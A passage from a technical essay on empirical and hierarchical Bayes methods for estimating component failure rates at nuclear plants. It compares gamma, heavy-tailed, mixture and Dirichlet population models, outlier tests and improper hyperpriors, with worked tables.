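The NRC was already paying for work on the method when Morris's paper appeared. Hill, Heger and Koen (1984), in *The Application of Stein and Related Parametric Empirical Bayes Estimators*, extended it to Poisson counts with unequal exposures, the kind of data in reliability databases. Rather than using maximum likelihood, they fitted the population distribution by repeatedly matching its mean and variance to weighted averages of the data. They applied the method to eight kinds of globe valve, grouped by what opens and closes them. Hydraulic valves had leaked seven times in 1.7 million hours, and pooling reduced their estimate from 4.14 to 3.35 leaks per million hours. Valves worked by a small explosive charge had not leaked in 0.55 million hours, and pooling raised their estimate from zero to 0.56.

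Hill and colleagues point out that the true rate for the explosive valves is zero, because valves of that design cannot leak. They had first remarked that the rate was surely not zero, since the exposure was so short. An engineer would have known before seeing any counts that these valves were not exchangeable with the other seven kinds, but no one could have learned this from the counts.

In simulations based on the valve data, pooling reduced the total squared error by about 18%. Nearly all of the improvement was for valve types with little exposure. For manual valves, which had 237 million hours of exposure, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than separate estimates. The simulations favoured the method because Hill and colleagues drew the true rates from the gamma population that it assumes. They called the results very promising but wanted more work before anyone used the method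 regularly.

The method did come into regular use. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS* documents the version built into RADS, a program for analysing NRC reliability data. The laboratory suggests using the method when a chi-square test rejects a common rate or when engineers have reason to expect variation. An analyst could instead set aside one odd plant and pool the rest, but removing one outlier often exposes another, and fitting a population takes fewer parameters.

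The search for α̂ and β̂ sometimes fails to converge. If the counts scatter no more than a single common rate would predict, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows with α/β fixed, and the fitted population narrows towards a point. RADS stops when β exceeds the total exposure in the data set, because a plant's interval would then be shorter than if all the plants were treated as identical. It then reports that the population is concentrated at a single value. With few failures this can easily happen even when the plants differ, because the chance scatter in small counts hides the differences. *Fitting of Failure Rate Data to a Closed Form Solution*, a U.S. Department of Energy record, states that current algorithms for the gamma-Poisson fit do not give consistent answers, and proposes matching moments with an explicit formula instead.

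### Vaurio's shortcut and fleets without failures

Moment matching for failure rates goes back at least to the 1980s. Vaurio (1987), in *On Analytic Empirical Bayes Estimation of Failure Rates*, fits the gamma by a special form of it, chosen so that the results agree with classical confidence limits. In the simple case of equal exposures, as Bunea and colleagues describe it, the analyst computes a mean m and a variance V from the plants' observed rates and sets

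α = m²/V and β = m/V

V includes an adjustment that keeps it above zero as long as at least one plant has had a failure, so the fit does not collapse when the plants' rates are equal. The fit also needs no search, and Vaurio and Jänkälä, in *Evaluation and Comparison of Estimation Methods for Failure Rates and Probabilities* (2004), argue that this matters in practice. Two-stage methods need multidimensional integrals for each of the hundreds of components in a realistic risk assessment, and other researchers had found that the answers could change with the order and limits of integration.

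Bunea and colleagues object that Vaurio's method cannot handle a population of only two plants, or one in which no plant has had a failure. The second objection also applies to maximum likelihood. If every count is zero, the likelihood is highest for a population in which every rate is zero, which is the estimate that pooling was supposed to avoid. The analyst therefore needs information beyond these counts. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, list several sources: a deliberately vague prior, records from similar equipment that has failed, a prior constrained to a mean that engineers consider reasonable, or separate estimates for the parts of a system that do have failures.

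Vaurio's estimate for a plant without failures in a failure-prone fleet was less than half the estimate from Bunea and colleagues' two-stage model, but the two are nearly equal in the opposite case. With five failures in 10,000 hours at one plant and none at five others, Vaurio's method gives 0.487 failures per 1,000 hours and the two-stage model gives 0.503. The estimates therefore differ most where an error would make a plant look safer than it is.

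### Counts that enter twice

Maximum likelihood uses the data twice, a practice Bunea and colleagues criticise in Vaurio's method. This makes a modest difference for the offsite-power source with five events. Leaving that source out and refitting the other 22 gives a shape of about 2.35 and 28.5 years. Updating that population distribution with the five events gives a rate of 0.147 a year, compared with 0.160 when the fit includes the source.

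With a hundred plants, including a plant's own data in the population fit would hardly matter. If there are fewer, the analyst can refit the population distribution once for each plant, leaving that plant out as Kaplan's first stage does. This takes little time on a modern computer.

### Uncertainty in the fitted population

Treating α̂ and β̂ as known is harder to defend. For the offsite-power data, the curvature of the likelihood implies standard errors of about 1.8 for α̂ and 21 years for β̂, nearly as large as the estimates. The two errors are strongly correlated and partly cancel in the mean, α̂/β̂, which is much better determined, with a standard error of about 0.02. But the shrinking factor depends on β̂ alone, so it is quite uncertain how far each source's estimate should move.

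Morris had seen the problem and added a term to the variance of each estimate. The term is proportional to the squared distance between the unit's measurement and the group mean, because an error in the shrinkage factor changes the estimate more when that distance is large. The term gets smaller as the number of units grows.

RADS uses a correction that Kass and Steffey published in 1989. The total variance of a plant's rate has two parts, the variance if α and β were known and the variance of the plant's estimate as α and β range over their plausible values. Plain empirical Bayes includes only the first part. The correction approximates the second from the slope of the estimate:

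Var(λᵢ) ≈ (α̂ + kᵢ)/(β̂ + Tᵢ)² + gᵢᵀ S gᵢ

Here gᵢ holds the derivatives of (α + kᵢ)/(β + Tᵢ) with respect to α and β, and S is the covariance matrix of the two fitted parameters. The standard deviation rises from 0.060 to about 0.071 for the source with five events, and from 0.029 to about 0.036 for the source with no events in 26.32 years. Both intervals become roughly a fifth longer, while the estimates stay at 0.160 and 0.043. RADS then finds the gamma distribution with this mean and variance.

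This correction answers most of the criticism when there are a few dozen units and the likelihood has a clear peak. But it is only a first-order approximation, and it assumes that the estimate changes almost linearly over the plausible range of α and β, which is doubtful with standard errors as large as these. When the search ends in a population with no spread, the likelihood has no peak at which to measure the curvature, and the correction cannot restore the missing variation.

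### A test on later failures

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations, in which the researcher chooses the true rates. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, instead tested them on records from American plants. The records came from the NRC's operating experience database and covered five types of component that fail while running: accumulators, air handling units, chillers, motor-driven compressors and motor-driven pumps. Gribok and colleagues used nine methods to estimate each plant's failure rate from the years 1998 to 2000. They then compared the estimates with each plant's observed rate from 2001 to 2015, which they treated as the true rate, and calculated the root-mean-square error across plants.

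The nine methods fell into three groups.

| Error | Methods |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Nonparametric empirical Bayes, James–Stein, one industry-average rate |
| Middle | Each plant's own rate, three gamma-based empirical Bayes fits |
| Highest | Two noninformative priors updated with each plant's own data |

The best methods sometimes had only about half the error of the plant-only estimates. The nonparametric method, which ranked first, estimates the population distribution without assuming a gamma or any other family, only that the curve is smooth. The gamma fits, which include maximum likelihood, did about as well as using each plant's own rate. Gribok and colleagues conclude that both parametric and nonparametric empirical Bayes predicted the later data best, but among the parametric methods this seems to be true only of James–Stein. It is less surprising that the noninformative priors did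 poorly. The Jeffreys prior, for example, adds half a failure to every plant's count, which is a lot when most plants have had none in three years.

Even the best method did not improve the estimate for every plant. The table gives the number of plants for which the nonparametric estimate had a larger error than the plant's own rate.

| Component | Plants | Worse off with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulators | 34 | 13 |
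| Air handling units | 34 | 14 |
| Chillers | 22 | 3 |
| Motor-driven compressors | 29 | 12 |
| Motor-driven pumps | 99 | 33 |

In all, pooling made the estimate worse in 75 of 218 cases. Gribok and colleagues note that the loss of accuracy can be severe for a plant with an unusually high failure rate, and that nobody can know in advance which plants' estimates will get worse. They advise using empirical or hierarchical Bayes for accuracy across the industry, but looking at all available methods when only one plant matters. The journal version, *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment* (2020), adds simulated data and again finds that the improvement is not uniform.

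These counts probably overstate the harm. Suppose a pump has a low but nonzero failure rate and does not fail in either period. Its plant-only estimate is zero, and so is the "true" rate in the test, so the plant-only method gets a perfect score for an estimate that is certainly too low. Any pooled estimate above zero scores worse, even if it is closer to the real rate.

The success of the industry average surprised Gribok and colleagues, since a chi-square test had firmly rejected the hypothesis that all plants have the same rate. The test shows that plants differ, but not that three years of data are enough to measure how much any one plant differs from the rest. If the population is a gamma with mean m, the average squared errors for a plant with T years of exposure are

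- m/T for the plant's own rate
- m/β for the population mean
- m/(β + T) for partial pooling with known α and β

The population mean therefore has a smaller typical error than the plant's own rate whenever T is less than β, even when the plants certainly differ. In the offsite-power data, T is less than β for 21 of the 23 sources. With 10 years of exposure there, the typical error would be 0.096 events a year for the plant's own rate, 0.063 for the population mean and 0.053 for the posterior mean, which combines the two.

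By the same formula, partial pooling should also have beaten the industry average, but the gamma fits did not. The cause could be a poor estimate of β, a population that is not close to a gamma, or a change in the plants' rates between the two periods. If a plant with many failures before 2000 had then repaired or replaced the equipment responsible, its early record would have been a poor guide to the next 15 years, and an estimate that ignored that record would have done better.

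## Plants that differ from the rest: robust and mixture models, from 1985

Gribok and colleagues warned that pooling can badly distort the estimate for a plant with an unusually high failure rate, and the gamma update shows why. Suppose a pump's true failure rate is about one a year, and it fails 3 times in its first 3 years. With the Gamma(1.2, 10) population, its estimated rate is (1.2 + 3)/(10 + 3) = 0.32 a year, less than a third of the true rate. The weight on the plant's own record, 3/13, depends only on its exposure. If the pump had failed 9 times, the weight would be the same and the estimate would be 0.78 a year, against an observed rate of 3.0.

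An outlier also affects the estimates for every other plant, and can almost eliminate pooling among them. If nine plants have true rates that average 0.10 a year with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gamma with that mean and variance is Gamma(4, 40), which counts for 40 years of experience. Adding a tenth plant with a rate of 1.0 changes the matching gamma to Gamma(0.48, 2.53), which counts for less than 3 years. The estimate for an ordinary plant with no failures in 10 years then falls from 0.080 to 0.038, and the estimate for one with 3 failures in 10 years rises from 0.14 to 0.28.

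### A population with heavy tails

Donald Gaver of the Naval Postgraduate School in California proposed a population distribution with heavier tails than the lognormal, so that a few plants could have failure rates far from the rest. *Discrepancy-Tolerant Hierarchical Poisson Event-Rate Analyses* (Gaver, 1985) kept a bell curve for the logarithm of the failure rate but gave it heavier tails. *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates* (Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh, 1986), a version of which appeared in *Technometrics* in 1987, developed this into the log-Student-t population, in which the log rate follows a Student-t distribution with centre μ, scale σ and ν degrees of freedom. The tails are heavy when ν is small, and the population approaches the lognormal as ν grows. With ν = 5, about one plant in 200 has a log rate more than 4σ above μ, compared with about one in 30,000 under a lognormal.

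The most probable log failure rate for a plant with k failures in T years solves the equation

λ̂T = k − (z/σ) w(z), where z = (ln λ̂ − μ)/σ and w(z) = [(ν + 1)/ν] / (1 + z²/ν)

The left side is the number of failures the estimate implies over the plant's exposure, so the last term is the number of failures that pooling takes away from a plant above the median or adds to one below it. Under a lognormal, the weight w is always 1, so this pull keeps growing as the plant's estimated rate moves away from the centre. Under a Student-t, w shrinks as that distance grows. The table gives the pull in failures when σ = 1.

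| Distance from the median, z | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| Log-Student-t, ν = 5 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

The heavy-tailed population distribution shrinks estimates for plants near the median slightly more than the lognormal does. Beyond about 2σ its shrinkage weakens, and the estimate for a plant far enough out stays close to that plant's own rate.

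The gamma update fits the same pattern, with a pull of βλ̂ − α failures. For plants with high rates, the pull grows in proportion to the rate, faster than under a lognormal. For plants with low rates, it never adds more than α failures. A gamma prior therefore already allows fairly well for unusually good plants, but it strongly pulls down the estimates for unusually bad ones.

*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2025) compares two other heavy-tailed population shapes for normally distributed measurements. As a measurement moves farther from the rest, the pull levels off at a constant under a double-exponential population and approaches zero under a Cauchy population (a Student-t with ν = 1).

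The analyst has to choose ν. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh treated it as a tuning value because a small group of plants is unlikely to contain enough information to estimate it accurately. *Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials* (2026) instead uses a double-exponential population, which has only a scale to estimate. This avoids choosing ν but still assumes the tail's shape in advance.

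A heavy-tailed population can also give a posterior with two peaks, one near the median and one near the plant's own rate. A single best estimate then hides that the record has two quite different explanations. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh found no such case in their data.

### Feedwater losses, ship systems and pumps

Gaver tried the method on Kaplan's records of how often 30 nuclear plants lost feedwater flow (feedwater is the water a plant turns into steam). The fitted median is about 2.6 losses a year. The table compares an almost lognormal population (ν = 75) with a heavy-tailed one (ν = 4) for five of the plants.

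| Plant | Events | Years | Own rate | ν = 75 | ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 21 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 23 | 35 | 5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The large changes are all for plants with few events, so the heavy tails mainly make the safest-looking plants look even safer. The estimate for plant 3 depends partly on a shortcut. The plant had no events and the logarithm of zero is infinite, so Gaver computed its weight as if it had had a third of an event. Calculating the weight from the estimate, as the equation above requires, gives an estimate of about 0.15 instead of 0.087. Both are far below 0.59, and both are too low if plant 3 was just lucky for eight years.

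Heavy tails make no difference for plant 21, which has a high observed rate and little exposure and so comes closest to the problem at the start of this section. Its rate is about twice the median, but that is only 1.2σ out on the log scale, which is not far enough to reduce the weight.

The method makes more difference when there are many units and a few are extreme. Gaver also analysed a year of failures in 254 systems aboard a Navy ship, of which 178 had no failures and one had 11. The near-lognormal population reduced the estimate for the system with 11 failures to 8.6, and the heavy-tailed one reduced it only to 10.2.

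The best-known data set from this work covers pumps in ten systems at the Farley 1 nuclear plant in Alabama. Statisticians later reused it as a textbook example. *Pumps*, from the documentation of the statistical software package Mamba, fits it with a gamma distribution for the failure rates. The table compares six of those gamma estimates with lognormal and log-Student-t estimates (ν = 5). The last two columns use Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh's one-step approximation, with a median of 0.36 and σ of 1.29 from matching the mean and variance of the log rates. All rates are failures per 1,000 hours.

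| Pump | Failures | Thousand hours | Own rate | Gamma | Lognormal | Log-Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 94.3 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.91 | 1.56 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 22 | 10.5 | 2.10 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The heavy tails hardly matter here. The pumps' failure rates differ by a factor of 40, so the fitted population distribution is wide, and every pump lies within two standard deviations of its centre.

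Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh suspected the spread was so wide because there were two kinds of pump. The four with the most exposure (1, 3, 4 and 6) ran continuously, while the other six ran intermittently or were on standby. Together the continuous pumps failed 43 times in 314,400 hours (0.14 per 1,000 hours) and the others 32 times in 35,600 hours (0.90 per 1,000 hours). The split is imperfect, since pump 2 has a low rate for its group and pump 6 a high one, but fitting the groups separately gave more consistent estimates within each.

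Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh found that the choice of population distribution made no enormous difference across the three data sets in their report, which also included air conditioners on 13 aircraft. They saw little sign that a gamma distribution pulled the highest rates down too far, and concluded that using one "may be relatively harmless". But most of the highest rates in these data came from long records, so the conclusion does not cover a new plant with a high failure rate and only a year or two of exposure.

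### Mixtures of ordinary and deviant plants

When analysts suspect two kinds of plant but do not know which is which, they can use a population with two parts. Suppose 90% of plants come from the ordinary group, Gamma(4, 40), and 10% from a deviant group, Gamma(2, 2), with a mean of 1.0 failure a year. The negative binomial formula used for maximum likelihood gives the probability of a plant's record under each group, and Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the plant is deviant:

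P(deviant | k, T) = 0.1 P(k | 2, 2) / [0.1 P(k | 2, 2) + 0.9 P(k | 4, 40)]

A record of 3 failures in 3 years has probability 0.0051 if the plant is ordinary and 0.138 if it is deviant. The probability that the plant is deviant is therefore 0.0138/(0.0138 + 0.0046) = 0.75. Its estimated rate is 7/43 = 0.16 failures per year if ordinary and 5/5 = 1.0 if deviant, and weighting these by the probability of each group gives 0.79.

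| Record | Ordinary group only | One wide gamma | Probability deviant | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 years | 0.080 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 3 in 10 years | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1 year | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 3 in 3 years | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 10 in 10 years | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The wide gamma in the third column is the Gamma(0.48, 2.53) that resulted from including the tenth plant. The mixture avoids both problems caused by this wide gamma. Estimates for plants with ordinary records still draw heavily on the other plants' data, and the estimate for a plant with a long bad record stays close to its observed rate. The last three records all have an observed rate of 1.0 a year, but the model assigns a high probability that such a plant is deviant only after several years of exposure.

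Robert Youngblood and Corwin Atwood proposed mixture priors for a related problem, in which one system's performance may have changed recently. There is often plenty of historical evidence but too little current data to judge present performance from that data alone (Youngblood and Atwood, 2005, *Mixture priors for Bayesian performance monitoring 1*). The calculation stays simple because a mixture of conjugate distributions is itself conjugate (Atwood and Youngblood, 2005, *Mixture priors for Bayesian performance monitoring 2*). The analyst updates each distribution by the usual rule and then adjusts the weights.

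A plant's estimated failure rate can depend heavily on the assumed share of deviant plants. If that share were 1% instead of 10%, the probability that a plant with 3 failures in 3 years is deviant would fall from 0.75 to 0.22, and its estimated rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.34. Estimating the share from data takes many plants, and estimating how failure rates vary among deviant plants takes several deviant ones. An average such as 0.79 can also mislead, because under the model, the plant's rate is most likely near 0.16 or around 1.0. The 0.75 probability that the plant is deviant is probably more useful for deciding whether to inspect the pump.

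### The Dirichlet model

Bunea and colleagues dropped the assumption of a smooth curve. Their two-stage model divides the range of possible failure rates into a few cells, each with an unknown probability and a uniform density inside it. The hyperprior on these probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution under which every set of cell probabilities is equally likely. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

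The updating rule is easiest to see if the other plants' rates are known exactly. With c cells and n other plants, of which mⱼ have rates in cell j, the probability that the next plant's rate lies in cell j is

(mⱼ + 1)/(n + c)

If three of four plants lie in the third of four cells and one lies in the fourth, the four probabilities are 1/8, 1/8, 4/8 and 2/8. An outlying plant raises the count in its own cell and leaves the ratios between the other cells unchanged, so it cannot stretch the whole curve as it would with a gamma distribution. In practice the plants' rates are uncertain, so the model sums over every possible assignment of plants to cells. Ten plants and four cells give about a million terms, but each has an exact formula. In 2003, the calculation for seven plants took about ten minutes on a spreadsheet.

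The table shows results for three data sets from Germany's ZEDB, in failures per million hours.

| | Dirichlet | Gamma | Lognormal | Vaurio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, median | 78 | 70 | 59 | 68 |
| Set 1, 95th percentile | 234 | 130 | 144 | 173 |
| Set 2, median | 213 | 172 | 77 | 114 |
| Set 2, 95th percentile | 432 | 345 | 206 | 274 |
| Set 3, median | 475 | 258 | 62 | 219 |
| Set 3, 95th percentile | 925 | 741 | 340 | 764 |

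Bunea and colleagues describe the Dirichlet results as somewhat more conservative than the others, but the second set suggests a problem with the model. The plant of interest had 2 failures in 12,000 hours, or 167 per million hours, and the other five plants together had 2 in 42,000 hours, or 48 per million. Pooling should therefore lower the estimate, but the Dirichlet model's mean is 232 without the other plants and 231 with them, both well above the plant's own rate.

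The uniform density inside each cell seems to be the cause. A uniform prior on a failure rate acts roughly like one extra failure, and when cells are wide, data from the other plants have little effect on where in a cell the estimate falls. The same effect appears in a simulated case where one plant has 5 failures in 1,000 hours and five others have none. The estimate for the first plant is 5.61 per 1,000 hours, higher than its observed rate of 5.0.

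Narrower cells would help, but a small fleet has too few plants to fill them. Bunea and colleagues suggest using no more than about four cells for 10 to 15 plants, so that the data can outweigh the hyperprior. They also found that the results were somewhat sensitive to the number of cells and their end points, and recommended further development before practical use. The analyst avoids assuming a particular curve but has to choose the cells instead, which reduces the benefit.

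### Telling an outlier from bad luck

Some plant always has the worst record, even in a fleet of identical plants. To judge whether it is unusual, an analyst can leave it out, fit the population distribution to the other plants and calculate how surprising its record would be under that fit. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*, test whether a unit's own data conflict with the prediction from all the other units, treating the two as independent sources of evidence. Their test gives a p-value that exactly or closely matches the one from the full leave-one-out comparison.

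The population distribution fitted to the other 22 sources gives an 8% chance of five or more events at the offsite-power source that had five. That chance would be higher if the calculation included uncertainty in the two fitted parameters. Among 23 sources, one or two results this extreme could easily occur by chance, so there is no good reason to call this source an outlier.

Leaving the unit out of the fit matters because an outlier widens the population the analyst compares it with. Including the five-event source raises the chance from 8% to 10%. The effect is larger in a small group, and two bad plants can make each other look less unusual, since each stays in the fit when the analyst removes the other.

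Predictions from small groups are also weak. Kaplan's generic prior for plant D, built from plants B and E on the four-point grid, gives a 14% chance of two or more failures in 6 years. Plant D would have needed four failures, a rate more than six times the prior's average, for the chance of a count at least that high to fall below 5%. Unusually good plants are even harder to detect. Under the Gamma(1.2, 10) population, two-thirds of plants would have no failures in four years, so plant A's record fits an excellent pump and an ordinary one about equally well.

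Refitting the model once per unit can be slow when each fit relies on random sampling. *Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (2017) speeds up the conflict test with a numerical approximation. Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, calculates diagnostics from an existing set of random samples, and can flag a unit that fits badly even if it has little effect on the fitted model. Neither method can add information missing from the records. If a check flags a plant, the next step is to find out how it differs, as with the continuously running pumps at Farley.

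### The price of tolerance

A model that keeps a truly unusual plant's estimated rate close to its own record also corrects less for bad luck in an ordinary plant's record. Morris's data on 18 baseball players show both effects, because the players' later averages revealed who was exceptional. Bradley Efron called this difficulty the Clemente problem, after Roberto Clemente, the player with the best start. The table's estimates come from Pericchi and Pérez, who fitted models with normal and Cauchy population distributions.

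| Player | First 45 at-bats | Normal | Cauchy | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .314 | .346 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .282 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .245 | .238 | .316 |

Assuming a Cauchy population improves Clemente's estimate considerably. Pericchi and Pérez (2026) add in the journal version that the robust models' 80% prediction intervals contain his later average, while the conventional models' intervals do not. Johnstone had been lucky and Munson unlucky, so the normal population's stronger pull toward the mean gave better estimates for both of them.

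Compared with the normal population, the Cauchy population lowered the total squared error by 5%, but it made the estimate worse for 11 of the 18 players and better for only five. The total squared error for the 17 players other than Clemente rose by about 6%, so the overall gain depended on the group including one truly exceptional player.

Gaver's simulations favoured heavy tails more clearly because the true rates came from a heavy-tailed population. For the simulations with 45 units, the table gives the mean squared error for the units with the lowest, middle and highest true rates.

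| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own record | 0.011 | 0.13 | 2.61 |
| Near-lognormal, ν = 75 | 0.044 | 0.069 | 2.71 |
| Heavy-tailed, ν = 4 | 0.030 | 0.067 | 2.65 |

Heavy-tailed populations recovered some of the accuracy that pooling had lost for the highest and lowest rates, and kept its benefit for the rates in between. The unit's own record still gave the smallest error at both extremes, and for the highest rate the heavy tails improved on the near-lognormal population by only about 2%.

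## Full hierarchical Bayes and the dispute over hyperpriors, 1987 to 2008

A gamma, lognormal or heavy-tailed population distribution needs values for its hyperparameters, and most of the methods described since Kaplan's use the single set that fits best. Full hierarchical Bayes instead puts a hyperprior h(α, β) on them and averages over every set that the records leave plausible. For a gamma population, the posterior for plant i is

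p(λᵢ | all data) = ∫∫ Gamma(λᵢ; α + kᵢ, β + Tᵢ) p(α, β | all data) dα dβ

with p(α, β | all data) ∝ L(α, β) h(α, β)

Here L is the negative binomial likelihood that empirical Bayes maximizes, and the first term inside the integral is the ordinary gamma update. The result is a mixture of the gamma updates for every possible population, each weighted by that population's fit to the records and by the hyperprior. Each count enters once, and the interval for a plant includes uncertainty about the population without a separate correction.

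Kaplan's grid is a coarse version of this calculation. It covers a limited range of populations, so an analyst who replaces it with a continuous hyperprior has to decide how much weight to give populations outside that range. From the late 1980s, analysts proposed several formulas for this weighting, and the choice among them mattered more than they had probably hoped.

### Hyperpriors meant to express ignorance

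Analysts who know nothing about α and β in advance may want a flat hyperprior, so that it adds no information. But whether a density is flat depends on how they write the model, since one that is flat in α is not flat in √α or ln α. Kass and Wasserman, in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, review the many rules that statisticians have devised to get around this problem. They give most attention to the rules of Harold Jeffreys, who at first held that such priors uniquely represent ignorance but later treated them as conventions.

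Jeffreys's general rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely data would determine the parameters near each value. Bunea and colleagues report that Hora and Iman (1990) applied this rule to the two parameters of a gamma population and obtained a hyperprior approximately proportional to 1/(β√α).

Pörn (1990), whose model produced the figures in Sweden's T-Book, put priors on two quantities that are easier to picture than α and β. One is the coefficient of variation v, the standard deviation of the plants' rates divided by their mean, which equals 1/√α for a gamma distribution. The other is M, the number of failures expected in a reference time T. Pörn treated v and M as independent, with densities 1/v and 1/√(M(1 + M)). The resulting joint density for α and β is 1/(β√(α(α + β/T))).

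Both hyperpriors are improper, meaning that the total area under each density is infinite. This is often harmless because multiplying an improper prior by a likelihood can give a posterior with a finite area, as happens with the Jeffreys prior for a single failure rate. For the hyperparameters of a gamma population, however, the posterior can also have infinite area.

### A ridge that never comes down

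If α and β grow by the same factor, the population's mean α/β stays the same while its spread shrinks. In the limit, all plants have the same rate, and L approaches the probability of the records under that rate. That probability may be well below the maximum of L, but it is not zero. A plot of L therefore has a ridge that extends indefinitely at roughly constant height, and the posterior has a finite integral only if the hyperprior falls fast enough along the ridge.

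The table gives values at points moving outwards along the ridge, with the mean held fixed. The third column accounts for lines of constant mean spreading apart as β grows.

| Hyperprior | Density in α and β | Weight along the ridge | Total weight up to β = B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | constant | β | grows as B² |
| Hora and Iman | 1/(β√α) | 1/√β | grows as √B |
| Pörn | 1/(β√(α(α + β/T))) | 1/β | grows as ln B |

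None of the totals is finite, so none of these hyperpriors gives a posterior distribution. A computer program still gives an answer because it has to cut off α and β somewhere. Bunea and colleagues cite a 1995 review of the Swedish method by Cooke and others at Delft, which found that different reasonable cut-offs could change the median and the 95th percentile by a factor of five. In their companion paper, they advise analysts to avoid improper hyperpriors unless someone can show that the posterior is proper.

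The invented plants A to E show which way the choice of hyperprior shifts the estimated rate. With the population mean fixed at 0.12 failures a year, only β is unknown. The likelihood peaks at a β of about 12 years, then falls as β increases and levels off at a value 2.7 times lower. The table gives the estimated rate for plant D, which had 2 failures in 6 years, under two hyperpriors.

| Upper limit on β (years) | Flat in β | Flat in the coefficient of variation |
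|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Under the first hyperprior, each extension of the limit adds more populations of nearly identical plants, and plant D's estimate falls toward the common rate of 0.12. An analyst who chose a wide range out of caution would in effect be pooling the plants completely. The second hyperprior is also improper, but it gives only a small share of the weight to the nearly identical populations, which all lie in a short interval near v = 0. The posterior is therefore proper, and the limit hardly affects the estimate.

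Bunea and colleagues go too far in saying that the gamma likelihood has no maximum, only a ridge along which it keeps rising. Their example has 12 plants, each observed for 24,000 hours, with 18 failures in total, and their plot stops at β = 5,000 hours. The likelihood is still rising there, but it peaks at a β of about 15,300 hours and an α of about 0.96, where it is about 18 times as high as on the far part of the ridge. The peak exists because these counts vary more than a common rate would predict. The posterior can be improper with or without a peak, because the ridge is infinitely long either way.

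### Few plants with long records

A proper hyperprior solves the problem of the cut-off, but in a small fleet it still shapes the answer, however long each plant runs. As exposure grows, the posterior for the hyperparameters θ approaches

p(θ | λ₁…λₙ) ∝ h(θ) ∏ᵢ p(λᵢ | θ)

which is what an analyst would have after reading n exact rates. More operating time does not increase n, which is the reason Bunea and colleagues give for the hyperprior's lasting influence.

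The table shows the size of the effect for a lognormal population. Suppose the analyst knows every plant's rate exactly, and the logarithms of those rates have a sample standard deviation of 1. The hyperprior is flat in μ, and the table compares three choices for σ. Each entry is the 95th percentile of the predictive distribution for a new unit divided by that distribution's median.

| Plants | Flat in σ | 1/σ | 1/σ² |
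|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | 14 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 30 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

If σ were known to be 1, the multiple would be 5.2. With 30 plants, the three hyperpriors nearly agree. With four, an analyst who treats them as interchangeable expressions of ignorance can change the upper limit for a new plant by a factor of seven by switching from one to another. Further operation at the four plants will not settle which limit is right.

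The hyperprior matters most for new plants and for plants with short records, which are also the ones with most to gain from pooling.

### Hofer's objection and the reply from Delft

Eduard Hofer criticized the two-stage models on other grounds. Bunea and colleagues, whose account of the dispute is partisan, trace it through three papers. The first, a 1997 paper that Hora and Iman co-authored, faulted their own 1990 paper for integrating in the wrong order. The order doesn't matter when the integrals are finite, but it can change the answer when they are not, so this criticism is closely related to the problem of improper hyperpriors.

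In two 1999 papers, one written with Peschke, Hofer traced the problem to a more basic error, which he called a "wrong chance mechanism", and proposed a different formula for the posterior. The Delft reply focuses on the formula's assumptions. Deriving the formula requires the conditional independence assumption CI.1, under which the plants' rates are independent once the hyperparameters are known. But Hofer also writes the joint distribution of the rates as a product of noninformative priors, one for each plant, which makes the rates independent even when the hyperparameters are unknown.

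Those two assumptions conflict. Let X be p(λ | θ), the density that the population with hyperparameters θ gives to some rate λ. X is uncertain because θ is. If two plants' rates are independent given θ, the joint density for both to equal λ is the average of X² over the hyperprior. If the rates are independent outright, it is the square of the average of X. These differ by the variance of X, so they agree only if X is the same for every θ. The hyperparameters would then have no bearing on the failure rates, and other plants' records would be useless.

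Bunea and colleagues show that, if CI.1 holds throughout, Hofer's formula reduces to the standard one it was meant to replace. Otherwise, they argue, the formula appears to rest on conflicting assumptions. They add that further debate should wait until the conditional independence assumptions and the derivation are clear. Their reply seems right on the argument as they present it, but it defends the form of the two-stage posterior and does not settle the choice of hyperprior.

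### Checking the ZEDB software

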